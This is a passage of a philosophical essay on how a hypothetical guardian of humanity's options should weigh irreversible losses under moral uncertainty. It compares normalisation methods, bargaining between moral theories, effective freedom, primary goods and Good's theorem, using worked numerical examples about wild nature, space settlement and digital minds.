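People normally tolerate a rough first estimate because later evidence will correct it, but correcting a credence does not undo an act based on it. If the guardian allows Z and the reflection then raises the credence in T3 to 0.9, the ban on digital minds will still be in force. The formula partly accounts for this by counting a 15% chance of a seven-point loss against Z. It does not account for the possibility that 0.15 was an unreasonable starting credence. It also gives no weight to theories nobody has thought of yet, which a later section discusses.

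### Why the theories share no scale

The calculation so far has treated a point on T2 as worth the same as a point on T3, but nothing in the theories supports this.

The scores work like temperatures: Celsius and Fahrenheit use different numbers but preserve the ratios between temperature differences. T3 implies that the gap between the digital civilisation and settling space is seven times the gap between settling space and living alongside wild nature. The scores 10, 3 and 2 express this as well as 20, 6 and 4 do. Multiplying every T3 score by a positive number k therefore leaves the theory unchanged, but the weighted loss from Z becomes 1.05k. If k is more than about 1.43, Z is worse than X.

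Economists know this problem from Kreps's theorem. Sadowski (2009) explains in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that representations of this kind can't distinguish a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have, because the formula uses only the product of the two. A T3 credence of 0.15 with a loss of 7 points gives the same expected loss as a credence of 0.30 with a loss of 3.5, so we couldn't infer from any ranking of option sets which pair the guardian had in mind.

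Later work has recovered some of the missing information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people rank a richer collection of sets and obtained uniqueness results that Kreps's model could not provide. Sadowski lets the rankings depend on information people receive. Ahn and Sarver (2013) combine a person's earlier choice between sets with her later choices from them, and show that together they determine the probabilities and the strength of the tastes. But in our case, people will make those later choices only when the reflection is over, long after the guardian needs the scale.

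Finding something two theories agree about does not always give us a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues test this on two closely related views. Utilitarians count every gain in wellbeing equally, while prioritarians count gains more when they go to people who are worse off. Both agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so we might set the value of one life equal on both views. But the exchange rate then depends on whose life we use. Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life by the square root of its length. For a person aged 16, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view. For a person aged 64, it is still 9 on the utilitarian view but only about 0.5 on the prioritarian view.

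Another of their examples is closer to the guardian's problem. Suppose that on ordinary morality an animal's welfare counts for one ten-thousandth as much as a human's, and a rival view makes them equal. We can reach the rival view by raising the value of animals ten-thousandfold or by lowering the value of humans by the same factor. If we raise the value of animals, eating chicken may be a terrible wrong, but if we lower the value of humans, it matters very little. We could read T3 in the same two ways, since perhaps digital experience is worth vastly more than people now suppose, or perhaps all the other goods are worth less. Z would be a calamity on the first reading but only a modest loss on the second.

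MacAskill and colleagues think that moral theories are often comparable, and that people can have credence in both versions. But they say that how much credence each version deserves is largely a question for moral theory itself, so the reflection has yet to answer it.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Even if two theories have no common scale, one can look for a fair way to combine them. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as the same size on every theory. In the example, T2's scores run from 0 to 10 and T3's from 2 to 10. Dividing by these ranges gives X a loss of 1.5/10 = 0.15 and Z a loss of 1.05/8 ≈ 0.13.

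MacAskill and colleagues object that giving theories the same range gives far too much influence to those that sort nearly everything into two groups. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in the view that lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the first as those ten billion lives are on the second. Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolute ban is only one in a hundred million.

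They prefer to equalise the *variance*, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. In practice this means dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

normalised score = (score − mean score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation across the six futures is 2.89 on T2 and 2.71 on T3. Dividing each loss by the matching standard deviation gives 1.5/2.89 = 0.52 for X and 1.05/2.71 = 0.39 for Z, so X is still worse.

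One argument for equalising standard deviations starts from a theory that scores every option equally and so never affects a decision. The further a theory's scores are from being equal, the more influence it has. If we treat each theory's scores as a point in space, with one dimension per option, the distance from the nearest uniform theory is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Equalising standard deviations therefore gives equal influence to theories with the same credence. A second argument reaches the same rule by considering how much a small increase in a theory's credence would improve the decision by that theory's standards.

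In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) compare variance normalization with several rivals. One uses the average distance from the median score, another the average difference between pairs of options. They consider two ways of defining equal say. Each rival follows from reasonable axioms under one definition, but only variance normalization does under both. They tentatively recommend it. A fourth collaborator on the project was less satisfied, and wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method had "in a certain sense" failed.

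### The measure over options comes back

Describing b as ten variants, as the biologist did, can also change this ranking. The table compares the methods on the original list and on the biologist's list of fifteen. The numbers are comparable only within the same row and the same list.

| What the method makes equal | X, six futures | Z, six futures | X, fifteen futures | Z, fifteen futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
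| Nothing (raw scores) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Range | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| Average difference between pairs | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

On the longer list, all three methods that use the spread of scores rank Z below X, because T3 gives all ten variants of b the same low score. These similar scores make it seem that little is at stake on T3, and the methods therefore stretch its scale to compensate.

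Repeating a score doesn't affect the range, because the highest and lowest scores stay the same. But the range is very sensitive to extreme cases. Suppose we add the permanent tyranny from the last section, and it scores −40 on T2 and 0 on T3. T2's range is now 50 and T3's is 10, so the loss for X falls to 0.03 and the loss for Z to about 0.11. Adding a future that neither proposal affects has reversed the ranking.

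MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which whether someone should divert a runaway train can depend on whether flicking the switch left and flicking it right count as one option or two. They respond that the method was incomplete without a *measure* over options, a rule that gives every option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. Splitting an option then splits its size. If b has a size of one-sixth, each of its ten variants gets one-sixtieth, the standard deviations stay the same, and X remains worse than Z.

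They call this response principled and satisfying, and it stops people from changing the result by relabelling. But someone still has to choose the sizes. Suppose we give the four space futures 65% of the total, b 30% and c 5%. The loss from X is now 0.56 and the loss from Z is 0.63. Giving digital minds a *smaller* share makes losing them worse for the same reason as before, which is that nearly all the remaining futures have similar scores on T3.

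Tarsney (2019) doubts that there is any natural way to define such a measure without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. He criticizes the Borda rule, which the book recommends for theories that only rank options, but the book uses the same measure for both methods.

One can measure the spread over the options available now ("narrow") or over every decision one might face ("broad"). The book leans towards the narrow measure, partly because nobody could survey all conceivable options. The paper on normalisation favours the broad measure, because any narrow method can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions.

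The narrow version is especially awkward for a guardian, whose option set shrinks each time it allows a proposal. In the list of fifteen futures with equal sizes, Z is worse than X, with a loss of 0.53 against 0.49. Suppose the guardian now allows Y, a treaty that causes no loss on any theory. Twelve futures remain, and normalising again gives a loss of 0.50 for X and 0.48 for Z, so allowing Y has reversed their order. MacAskill and colleagues accept that narrow methods behave this way and think the problem is tolerable in ordinary decisions.

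On the broad version, the paper weights each possible option set by the "fundamental prior probabilities" of facing it. The measure then depends on questions of fact rather than ethics, such as how likely it is that humanity will ever be able to create digital minds. The biologist also could not change the result by listing variants. But the guardian would need to assign a probability, before seeing any evidence, to every choice it could have faced, and it is hard to see how people would settle a dispute over such numbers.

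### Theories with enormous stakes

Leaving the scores as they are also causes a serious problem. Suppose a few people hold a fourth theory, T4, which values the number of minds. Computers might hold vast numbers of minds, so c scores a million on T4 and everything else scores 0. Even if T4 has a credence of only 0.001, Z's expected loss rises by 1,000 points, and no realistic change to the other credences would make X worse than Z.

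Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It is especially serious for a guardian, because anyone who wanted a veto could try to get one by inventing a theory with high enough scores. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation removes most of the problem, since T4 then adds less than 0.003 to the loss assigned to Z.

It may be wrong to remove T4's dominance so easily. If T1 and T4 both count lives and differ only over which lives count, their scores may share a scale, and T4's large numbers would then reflect how much is at stake on that theory. MacAskill and colleagues would keep such theories on their common scale and normalise them as a group. That would protect T2 and T3 from T4, but T1's scores would shrink almost to nothing beside T4's.

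### Bargaining between theories

Some philosophers have tried to do without a common scale. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with Jane, who is giving away her fortune but is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Many people think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. She can do this without knowing how a unit of value on one theory compares with a unit on the other.

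The guardian's choices are rarely like this, because it can't partly allow a ban that nobody could ever repeal. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that plain proportionality gives no answer when the options are all-or-nothing. It can also be disastrous. In one of their cases, a mine is flooding with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. On one theory, Jane should use her bricks to block the first shaft, and on the other, the second. If she divides the bricks between them, every animal dies, which is the worst outcome on both theories.

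Kaczmarek and colleagues propose imagining a representative for each theory and asking what the representatives would agree on. Suppose Jane is torn between a theory on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. If she splits her money between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects on births cancel out. If the two representatives could make a deal, both would prefer that she buy malaria nets, which neither ranks first but both consider worthwhile. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that this approach avoids comparisons between theories and also dissolves the problem of fanaticism.

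To see whether bargaining can weigh lost options, suppose the guardian can enforce only one veto, against either X or Z. A standard solution from the mathematician John Nash, adapted to use credences, maximises the product of the parties' gains, with each gain raised to the power of the party's credence. Let p be the chance that the guardian blocks X. Compared with letting both proposals through, T2's representative gains 5p and T3's gains 7(1 − p), while T1's has nothing at stake. So we maximise:

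(5p)^0.30 × (7(1 − p))^0.15

The answer is p = 2/3, and it stays the same if we multiply T3's scores by a thousand or describe b as ten variants. The guardian should hold a lottery that favours blocking X by two to one, which is the ratio of the credences.

This result is impressive for anyone worried about scales, but in this single decision the lottery reflects how credible each theory is, not how bad the loss would be. The answer would be the same if Z lowered the best score on T3 from 10 to 9.9 instead of to 3.

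Bargaining over many decisions at once would help. T3's representative could concede several minor matters in return for a veto on Z, and the deal would reflect how important Z is compared with everything else the representative cares about. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it plausible that a theory should get priority in the decisions where it has the most at stake, compared with its stakes in other decisions. A guardian that worked like this would tend to protect each theory from its worst losses, which seems close to what we want.

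The bargain also depends on what happens if the representatives fail to agree. If both proposals go ahead by default, the representatives of T2 and T3 have to give something up to get a veto. If the guardian blocks everything by default, either of them can refuse any deal that allows the feared proposal. Choosing between these defaults means deciding how cautious to be about lost options, which is much of what the weights were meant to determine.

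Bargaining doesn't remove scales completely either. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats Nash's solution as a "collective normalisation", since we could reach the same outcome by adding up suitably rescaled scores, with the bargain itself determining the scale. The post adds that every such method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one theory dictate. So closing a future that nobody was going to choose can change the agreement, much as Y reversed the ranking of X and Z above.

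### Property rights and suppositional desires

Harry Lloyd, who developed the bargaining approach with two other philosophers, has also proposed a version based on property rights. Each theory's representative owns a share of the resources equal to the credence in that theory and may trade with the others. This version suits losses that can be divided. For instance, T2's representative might use a 30% share to keep some of the wild areas out of the energy scheme, so that X no longer closes b entirely.

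For Z, the guardian could instead hand out a limited stock of veto rights. T1's representative would own more than half of the stock and have no use for it in the example, so T3's representative could buy enough to stop the ban. Each representative would compare gains and losses on only one theory, so nobody would need a common scale. The guardian would learn which losses the representatives prevented, but not how much weight to give each loss. The outcome would also depend on how many rights a veto requires, a number someone has to set in advance.

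The philosopher Nicholas Makins keeps the credence-weighted sum but scores each option by how strongly the person deciding would desire it, supposing a given theory is true. Ana can ask how much she would mind losing music if a good life consists in making beautiful things, and how much she would mind losing medicine if it consists in helping people. This works well for her because both answers measure the strength of her own desires, so she can compare them, and a theory that assigns huge values won't automatically produce a huge desire. Multiplying each answer by her credence in the corresponding theory would give her a weight for each lost option.

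The guardian acts for billions of people, who would answer these questions differently. Supposing T3 is true, one person might be desperate to save digital minds, while another with the same credences might be only mildly sorry to lose them. To combine their answers, the guardian would have to compare how strong different people's desires are, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe as formally the same problem as comparing theories.

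## Relying on what all moral views have reason to keep

Every method in the last section needed a credence in each theory, and most also needed a common scale. The guardian could avoid both by relying only on what the theories share. Two people who disagree about the best future may still agree that a particular loss does no harm, or that some things are worth keeping whatever the best future turns out to be.

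### Agreement about sets of options

James Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), which the economist first drafted in 1993, compares sets of options for someone who may turn out to have any of several preferences. If we put moral theories in place of preferences, set A offers at least as much *effective freedom* as set B when:

best score in A ≥ best score in B, on every admissible theory

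A offers more if its best score is also strictly higher on at least one theory.

In the six-futures example, Y leaves the best score on every theory unchanged, while X lowers only T2's and Z lowers only T3's. So X and Z are both worse than Y. We can't rank X against Z, because X leaves a higher best score on T3 and Z leaves a higher one on T2.

This is more agreement than one might expect, because the three theories disagree on whether settling space is better than living alongside wild nature, and on how either compares with a digital civilisation. A later review, *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), explains how this can happen with the example of Kamala, who likes Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and no fights, and on others she wants fights and no dancing, so her two rankings of four films are exact opposites. But both rankings favour a choice between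 the top film from each ranking over a choice between the two films in the middle.

Effective freedom also avoids several problems from earlier sections. Nobody has to supply credences, and the result stays the same if we multiply T3's scores by a thousand or describe b as ten variants.

In 1995, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed measuring freedom by a credence-weighted sum. Foster shows that a comparison by this sum holds for all possible credences exactly when it also holds by effective freedom. Y involves no loss whatever the credences are, while the order of X and Z depends on them.

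The ranges of credence in the last section are a middle course. They did not settle how X and Z rank. With narrower ranges, such as 0.28 to 0.32 for T2 and 0.13 to 0.17 for T3, X is worse than Z throughout, provided that a point on T2 is worth the same as a point on T3.

### What to do when the theories disagree

Arrow thought a concept of freedom has to rank every pair of sets to be useful in practice. A guardian can manage with a ranking that leaves out some pairs, but it still has to handle X and Z somehow.

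It could block any proposal that lowers the best score on at least one theory, which would stop both proposals, or only those that lower the best score on every theory, which would stop neither. Under the second rule, X and Z could even go ahead together, because someone who holds T1 would still have her favourite future.

The cautious rule looks better if the reflection is short. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an annotated version of MacAskill's essay on viatopia, suggests that AI far more capable than people could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long in calendar time. Going without the energy from X for ten years might be a small sacrifice for keeping b, but ten thousand years would be much harder to justify.

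However, the cautious rule forbids any action that even one theory rules out, so it can forbid every available action. Suppose a disease will destroy the last wild areas unless people use up a rare metal that digital minds would need. Using the metal closes option c and saving it closes option b, so the rule forbids both.

The permissive rule has the opposite fault, and might not block even human extinction. It allows extinction if that outcome is acceptable under even one admissible theory, and someone who holds T2 might think that wild nature without people is as good as b.

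Foster fills the gaps in the ranking by counting the options each set *effectively includes*. A set effectively includes an option if, on every theory, the set has something at least as good. After Y, the remaining set effectively includes all six futures, because a1 is as good as a2, a3 and a4. After X or Z, it effectively includes only five, so X and Z tie. But if the biologist again describes b as ten variants, the set left after X effectively includes five of the fifteen futures, while the set left after Z includes fourteen. X now looks far worse than Z, so counting brings back the problem of individuation.

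Everything so far assumes that people will choose a future after they learn which theory is right. Amartya Sen proposed a stricter test for cases where they must choose before they know. One set is at least as good as another only if it has a single member that is at least as good, on every theory, as everything in the other. Foster points out that this test sometimes can't even rank a set as equal to itself. In the example, no future is best on all three theories, so the guardian can't use the test to judge Y either. The agreement that Y is harmless therefore depends on the reflection succeeding.

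### Who counts as reasonable

The result depends largely on the list of admissible theories. The table shows what effective freedom implies about the three proposals as the list changes. The added sect believes the star in a2 is sacred, and scores a2 at 10 and every other future at 0.

| Theories admitted | Harmful proposals | Can we rank the harmful ones? |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | None | – |
| T1 and T2 | X | Only one |
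| T1 and T3 | Z | Only one |
| T1, T2 and T3 | X and Z | No |
| T1, T2, T3 and the sect's view | X, Y and Z | No |
| Every possible ranking of the futures | X, Y and Z | No |

Admitting the sect removes our one clear verdict, and leaving out T2 or T3 settles the dispute between X and Z. If we admit every possible ranking, one set offers more effective freedom than another only if it contains every option in the other and at least one more. Foster's way of filling the gaps then amounts to counting options.

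Someone has to decide which theories are admissible. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998), use the preferences a reasonable person might have, an approach that goes back to Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982). These need not be preferences anyone has now or expects to have later.

Romero-Medina (1998), in *More on Preference and Freedom*, considers which options such a person might choose. Suppose one prisoner can choose between beheading, hanging and the electric chair, and another only between hanging and the electric chair. Pattanaik and Xu count the options a reasonable person might pick from those available, so the first prisoner has more freedom. Romero-Medina adds life in prison to the list, though neither prisoner can have it, and counts an available option only if a reasonable person might pick it from the whole list. Everyone would pick life in prison,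 so both prisoners score zero.

That seems right about the prisoners, but neither count gives a sensible answer about Y. Someone who holds T1 might pick any of a1 to a4, so all six futures pass both tests, and Y is again the worst proposal because it removes three of them. To fix this, we could use a remark by Jones and Sugden, quoted by Romero-Medina, that having both of two options adds little diversity if any reasonable person would be indifferent between them. All three theories rank a1, a2, a3 and a4 equally. If we therefore count them as one option, Y is harmless and X and Z tie.

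Romero-Medina's test also ignores second-best options, which would matter to a guardian that had already made a mistake. After X, the best future left on T2 might be one with a few small nature reserves. Nobody would pick it from the original list, so losing it too would not count as a loss under his test. Romero-Medina considers a similar case in which everyone in a country agrees that only free newspapers are worth reading, but none are available. He removes the top choice from every reasonable person's ranking, counts again, and repeats this until the sets differ.

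All of these methods depend on what counts as "reasonable". Romero-Medina allows a reasonable person any preference that is not contradictory or illogical. On that reading, the sect and an admirer of permanent tyranny both count as reasonable, and the methods will yield hardly any verdicts. A stricter reading could exclude both and give the guardian a useful ranking, but only if the guardian first judges that some moral views don't deserve protection.

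This judgement is still more modest than setting weights, because the guardian only has to decide whether a theory is in or out. People who disagree bitterly about T2 and T3 might agree to leave out the tyrant's admirer. But excluding a theory is harsher than giving it a low credence, because it removes even the small influence the theory would have at a credence of 0.01, and the reflection might later support that theory. In many past societies, people who thought themselves reasonable would probably have excluded the view that slavery is wrong.

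Ryan's survey *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012) mentions that a list of preferences can also be inferred from how someone ranks sets of options, as in Kreps's theorem. A guardian that doesn't yet have a ranking can't use this method. Ryan also notes that impossibility results are not uncommon for those who start from a fixed list. To rank sets of options, they must also rank the sets with only one option, so they face the old problem of combining conflicting preferences into a single order.

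### Goods that are useful for any purpose

The guardian could instead look for agreement about means. The philosopher John Rawls gave the name *primary goods* to things that rational people want whatever else they want. In the *Viatopia* essay for Forethought, MacAskill lists health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and material wealth. He suggests that there are also *societal primary goods*, which would benefit a society whatever futures its people are aiming for:

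- material abundance;
- technological capability and the science behind it;
- coordination good enough to prevent wars and other contests that leave people worse off overall;
- gains from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

Low catastrophic risk is probably the strongest candidate for something all moral views have reason to keep, since most plans for the future need people to carry them out. But someone who expects a vast civilisation to contain more suffering than happiness may not want to make it safe. Coordination prevents wars that nobody wants, but also makes it easier to agree on a treaty like Y or a ban like Z. Trade lets people with different aims strike bargains, such as dividing up the galaxies. It appeals less to someone who thinks the last wild areas should never be for sale.

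It is even more doubtful that all moral views have reason to keep wealth and technological power. Several religious and philosophical traditions recommend a simple life, and some environmentalists believe that people already have too much power over nature. X is an energy scheme, so it would increase wealth. Z bans a technology, so it would reduce technological power. Someone who considered only these two goods would count X as an improvement and Z as a loss, but someone who holds T2 believes the reverse.

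A defender of the list can reply that nobody has to use wealth or power. A monk who inherits a fortune can give it away, and a society that could build digital minds can decide not to. This reply works for the monk, because giving the money away settles how he will live, but it is weaker for a society whose members disagree. If most of them hold T1 or T3, new technology can help them reach the futures they want by letting them do things that T2 condemns. This makes it harder for the minority who hold T2 to reach the future they want, so they might reasonably prefer everyone to stay less powerful.

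The philosopher Michael Sandel made a related objection to Rawls in 1982. He thought Rawls's list already relied on a liberal picture of people as wanting transferable resources for plans of their own. A shorter list would require fewer assumptions but give less guidance.

In the notes to MacAskill's essay, Forethought defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, by the credences of a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so people who care about how a future comes about can use the definition too. For example, they could deny that a future imposed by a benevolent dictator is near-best. For those who don't think value comes in amounts, the notes instead define a viatopia as a society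 with a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

To apply the main definition to the six futures, suppose that a best feasible outcome scores 10 and that we average scores across the theories, weighted by credence. If both X and Z go ahead, settling space is still worth 7.45, well above the pass mark of 5. A society could therefore permanently lose wild nature and digital minds and still be a viatopia on this measure, though on T3 alone it would score 3 and fail. Because the definition sets a pass mark for whole societies, it can't rank the losses of those that pass. A guardian would also need credences to apply it.

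Societal primary goods do settle some cases. A nuclear war or the permanent loss of most scientific knowledge would destroy several of these goods at once, and almost nobody's idea of a good future requires either. The guardian could block such acts with very wide support. But there are few cases this clear, and X, Y and Z are not among them.

### Protecting only the ability to reflect

A narrower mandate would protect only people's ability to think about values. The guardian would allow the loss of wild nature or digital minds unless it damaged that ability. The mandate would need something like Bostrom's condition that values must not become corrupted along the way. The guardian would therefore need some way to recognise corruption without first deciding which values are good.

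A promising way to identify corruption is to look at how a change in values came about. Not every change can count as corruption, because a reflection that never changed anyone's mind would be pointless. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have ruled out civil engineering, which she preferred, as unsuitable for women, which Foster calls agenda manipulation. Or a local chieftain may have pressed her to adopt his preferences (preference manipulation), or an official may have made the choice for her (choice manipulation). Foster thinks any of these could change how we judge the result, even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

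We can object to what happened to Jill without knowing whether teaching is better than engineering. Similarly, people with very different values could support the guardian in blocking a drug that makes people obedient, a police force that punishes dissent, and a ruler who plans to announce the outcome of the reflection on everyone's behalf.

The guardian's mandate is less clear beyond such cases. Agenda manipulation removes options, but so does every act, so a guardian that tried to prevent all removal of options would have to forbid everything. To identify preference manipulation, it would have to distinguish persuasion from pressure, which is hard because schools, advertisements and religious upbringings all change what people want, partly through argument and partly by other means.

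The guardian would therefore need standards of good reasoning, as would anyone who shares MacAskill's hope that better arguments will win. People dispute these standards too, though less than they dispute T2 and T3. For example, someone who believes revelation has already settled how to live may see endless open questioning as a temptation to resist.

Protecting reflection alone may also protect too little. If both X and Z go ahead, people can debate as freely as before, but nothing they learn about the three theories could change what they should do, as the last section showed. The guardian would also have to protect some of the futures that the reflection might recommend, and would need a way to choose which ones.

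Supporters of T3 could reply that Z damages reflection itself. Digital minds might reason better than people, and they might be the only ones able to judge the experiences T3 values. Supporters of T2 could say something similar about growing up near wild nature. Both arguments depend on how people's surroundings shape their values, which the next section discusses.

### Futures people can recognise as their own

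Another approach starts from higher-order values that people already hold, such as love, excellence and service. It keeps a future open for someone if:

- she can recognise it as one that might be hers under one of those values; and
- there is a realistic way for her to come to live it.

At sixteen, Ana can't know what being a parent would be like, and she may not want to find out. But she already values love, so she can see parenthood as a life she might have. A career in surgery is a form of service, but if she first thought of it at seventy, she would fail the second condition because she could not finish the training. The test should count routes that a modest reform could open, in addition to those that exist now. Otherwise it would repeat every exclusion in the present rules.

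This works quite well for one person. Ana can keep far more options open than she would if she followed her current tastes, without using resources to preserve lives that would mean nothing to her. The two conditions identify candidates but don't rank them, because she still has to weigh the resources needed to keep each future open.

For humanity, the list would probably be too long. Exploration covers a1 to a4, care for living things covers b, and richness of experience might cover c. If only some people need to recognise their values in a future, all six futures pass. If everyone must, c probably fails, because someone who holds T2 may see none of her values in it. The guardian again has to choose between protecting what anyone cares about and protecting only what everyone cares about.

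The test also fits badly with the purpose of a long reflection. Ana can ignore lives that fall outside all her values because she is looking after her own interests. But humanity wants to find out whether even its most general values are mistaken, and Bostrom suggested that the best outcomes may be ones nobody can yet imagine. Nobody could place such a future under a value they already hold, so a guardian relying on this test would let the option disappear without counting it as a loss.

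## When the weights affect the reflection that should correct them

The guardian could accept poor weights if people later noticed and corrected the mistakes. The causal circle from the second section makes correction harder because the weights also affect which values those people come to hold, so very different starting weights can look correct.

Suppose the guardian blocks every proposal with an expected loss above 1. If people start with a credence of 0.30 in T2, the energy scheme X has an expected loss of 1.50, so the guardian blocks it. Children keep growing up near forests and wetlands, and the credence stays at about 0.30. If people start at 0.15, the expected loss is 0.75, so X goes ahead. Later generations know wild nature only from films, and their credence in T2 falls to, say, 0.05. In both histories, people can look back at the guardian's decision and agree with it.

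### Why revision might be enough

Every inquiry has to start from something. Laskowski notes that people have long thought ethical knowledge comes from reflecting on cases and principles. We compare our general principles with our judgements about particular cases, revise whichever seem less secure, and continue until they fit together, a state Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared inquirers to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others. On this view, the guardian can begin with provisional weights as long as people can revise them.

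Decision theory offers a more exact argument for the same conclusion. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. Someone can either choose an act now or run a free experiment first:

value of choosing now = max over acts of (average value over the possible results)

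value of learning first = average over the possible results of (value of the best act given that result)

The second is never smaller, for the same reason that option value is never negative. It is larger if a result has any chance of changing the choice.

The "experiment" can be thinking alone, which is most of what a long reflection would involve. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if people regard the coming change of mind as learning. Suppose they might end up with a credence of 0.8 in some claim. If they trust the process, their present credence in the claim, conditional on ending up there, is also 0.8. The same holds for every other credence they might reach, so their present overall credence equals the average of their possible later credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

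### What has to stay fixed

The proof assumes that the experiment doesn't change the facts or the available acts. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for Abbott. Costello lights the match to check that it is dry, so they can't use it when they need it.

Thinking during a long reflection need not use anything up, but the acts the guardian allows in the meantime can. If X goes ahead, people who later accept T2 will be unable to act on it. X may also remove the experiences that would have led them to T2, such as years spent among wild animals. Fisher and Hanemann rule out this second problem by assuming independent learning, meaning that what people can learn doesn't depend on what they have already destroyed. Revision can correct the weights only if that assumption holds.

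Learning can also spoil an option directly. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, but not if she first reads a summary that names the villain, so she is better off choosing without the summary. Some ways of life may be spoiled in the same way. A community that follows its traditions without question might have something its descendants could not recover after centuries of debating the alternatives.

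The theorem also requires exact credences. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. If a guardian can't defend an exact figure for T2 and uses a range such as 0.25 to 0.35, it loses the theorem's general guarantee.

### A theorem about learning one's own values

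Good's theorem is usually applied to facts. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart for values. They imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first each sees only two possibilities, dividing the orange or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises she mainly wants the rind. They now see that "divide the orange" covers several acts, some much better than others. London and Mohseni use *refinement* to mean splitting an act into finer versions using a distinction the person had not considered.

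Their theorem for a single person has two main assumptions. The first is a reflection principle:

present value of an act = the value one expects it to have after refinement

Here an act's value after refinement is the average value of its versions, weighted by how likely each version is. The second assumption is that the person is unsure how the refinement will turn out, in that she gives some probability to every range of outcomes, and there is no chance that two versions will be exactly equal in value. Under these assumptions, refining the act that currently looks best always has a positive expected value.

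Suppose Ana's best option is medicine, which she values at 6. She expects either surgery or general practice to be worth 8 to her and the other 4, but she doesn't know which. If she commits to medicine and leaves the speciality to chance, she can expect 6. If she thinks first, she can choose the one worth 8. The proof rests on the same fact, that the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any average that includes both.

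Thinking uses resources, so London and Mohseni add a stopping rule for cases where each refinement uses the same amount and the gains shrink towards zero. A person should continue while the next expected gain is at least as large as the value of the resources it uses. If the expected gains are 2, 1 and 0.5 and each round uses resources worth 0.6, Ana should stop after two rounds.

They also show that refinement can sometimes reveal an act that is best on both of two conflicting values, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. The guardian might hope for this with X, since someone may find a version of the energy scheme that spares enough wild land to keep b open.

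This model covers only part of the guardian's problem. In the model, the acts remain available while the person thinks, but in the guardian's problem, b is permanently lost after X. London and Mohseni also set aside "transformative" experiences, which can change people in ways they could not foresee. Their results concern values that people already endorse and come to understand more precisely.

The reflection principle also fails if losing wild nature would predictably make people care less about it. If the guardian expects credence in T2 to fall after X whatever arguments people hear, it has reason to think that X would change people's minds without teaching them anything. It could count this against X without deciding whether T2 is true. However, the same test would count against ending censorship, because that would predictably move public opinion towards the forbidden views, and few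 people would call that shift corruption.

### A theory nobody has thought of

Now suppose that nobody has yet thought of T2, and that T1 and T3 share its credence in proportion to their own. Closing b doesn't lower the best score on either theory, so the credence formula gives X a loss of 0 and the guardian allows it. A century later someone works out T2, and it gains a credence of 0.30. On T2, the best remaining future scores 5 instead of 10. The guardian can now revise the loss from 0 to 1.50, but this doesn't reopen b.

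Gaps of this kind have probably been common. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that people in the past who tried to judge the value of the long-term future might have overlooked the moral relevance of animals and might not even have known that there was a universe to settle.

Someone who satisfied London and Mohseni's second assumption would not treat b as worthless, because she would give some probability to b turning out better than the stars. But the assumption doesn't determine how much. Their model can also include a "catch-all" act that stands for everything she has not considered. When she discovers a new act, she refines the catch-all, but she needs to give the catch-all a value before then.

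*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent who knows that she may be missing something. If she could list the possibilities she had overlooked, she could simply give them some credence. Since she can't, she makes two guesses, the probability ξ that an action will lead to something unforeseeable and the value v* of that discovery:

value of an action = ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × its expected value on the possibilities she knows

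Suppose settling space is worth 7.45 on the known theories, and the guardian thinks that exploring further first has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a discovery worth 10. If the guardian loses nothing by exploring, the expected value of exploring first is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7.45 ≈ 7.71. If settling space were already worth 9.9, exploring would add only 0.01. This gives the guardian a reason to keep exploring when the known prospects are poor. But v* is a guess about how valuable a surprise would be and doesn't describe the surprise, so the guardian can't use it to decide whether to save b or c.

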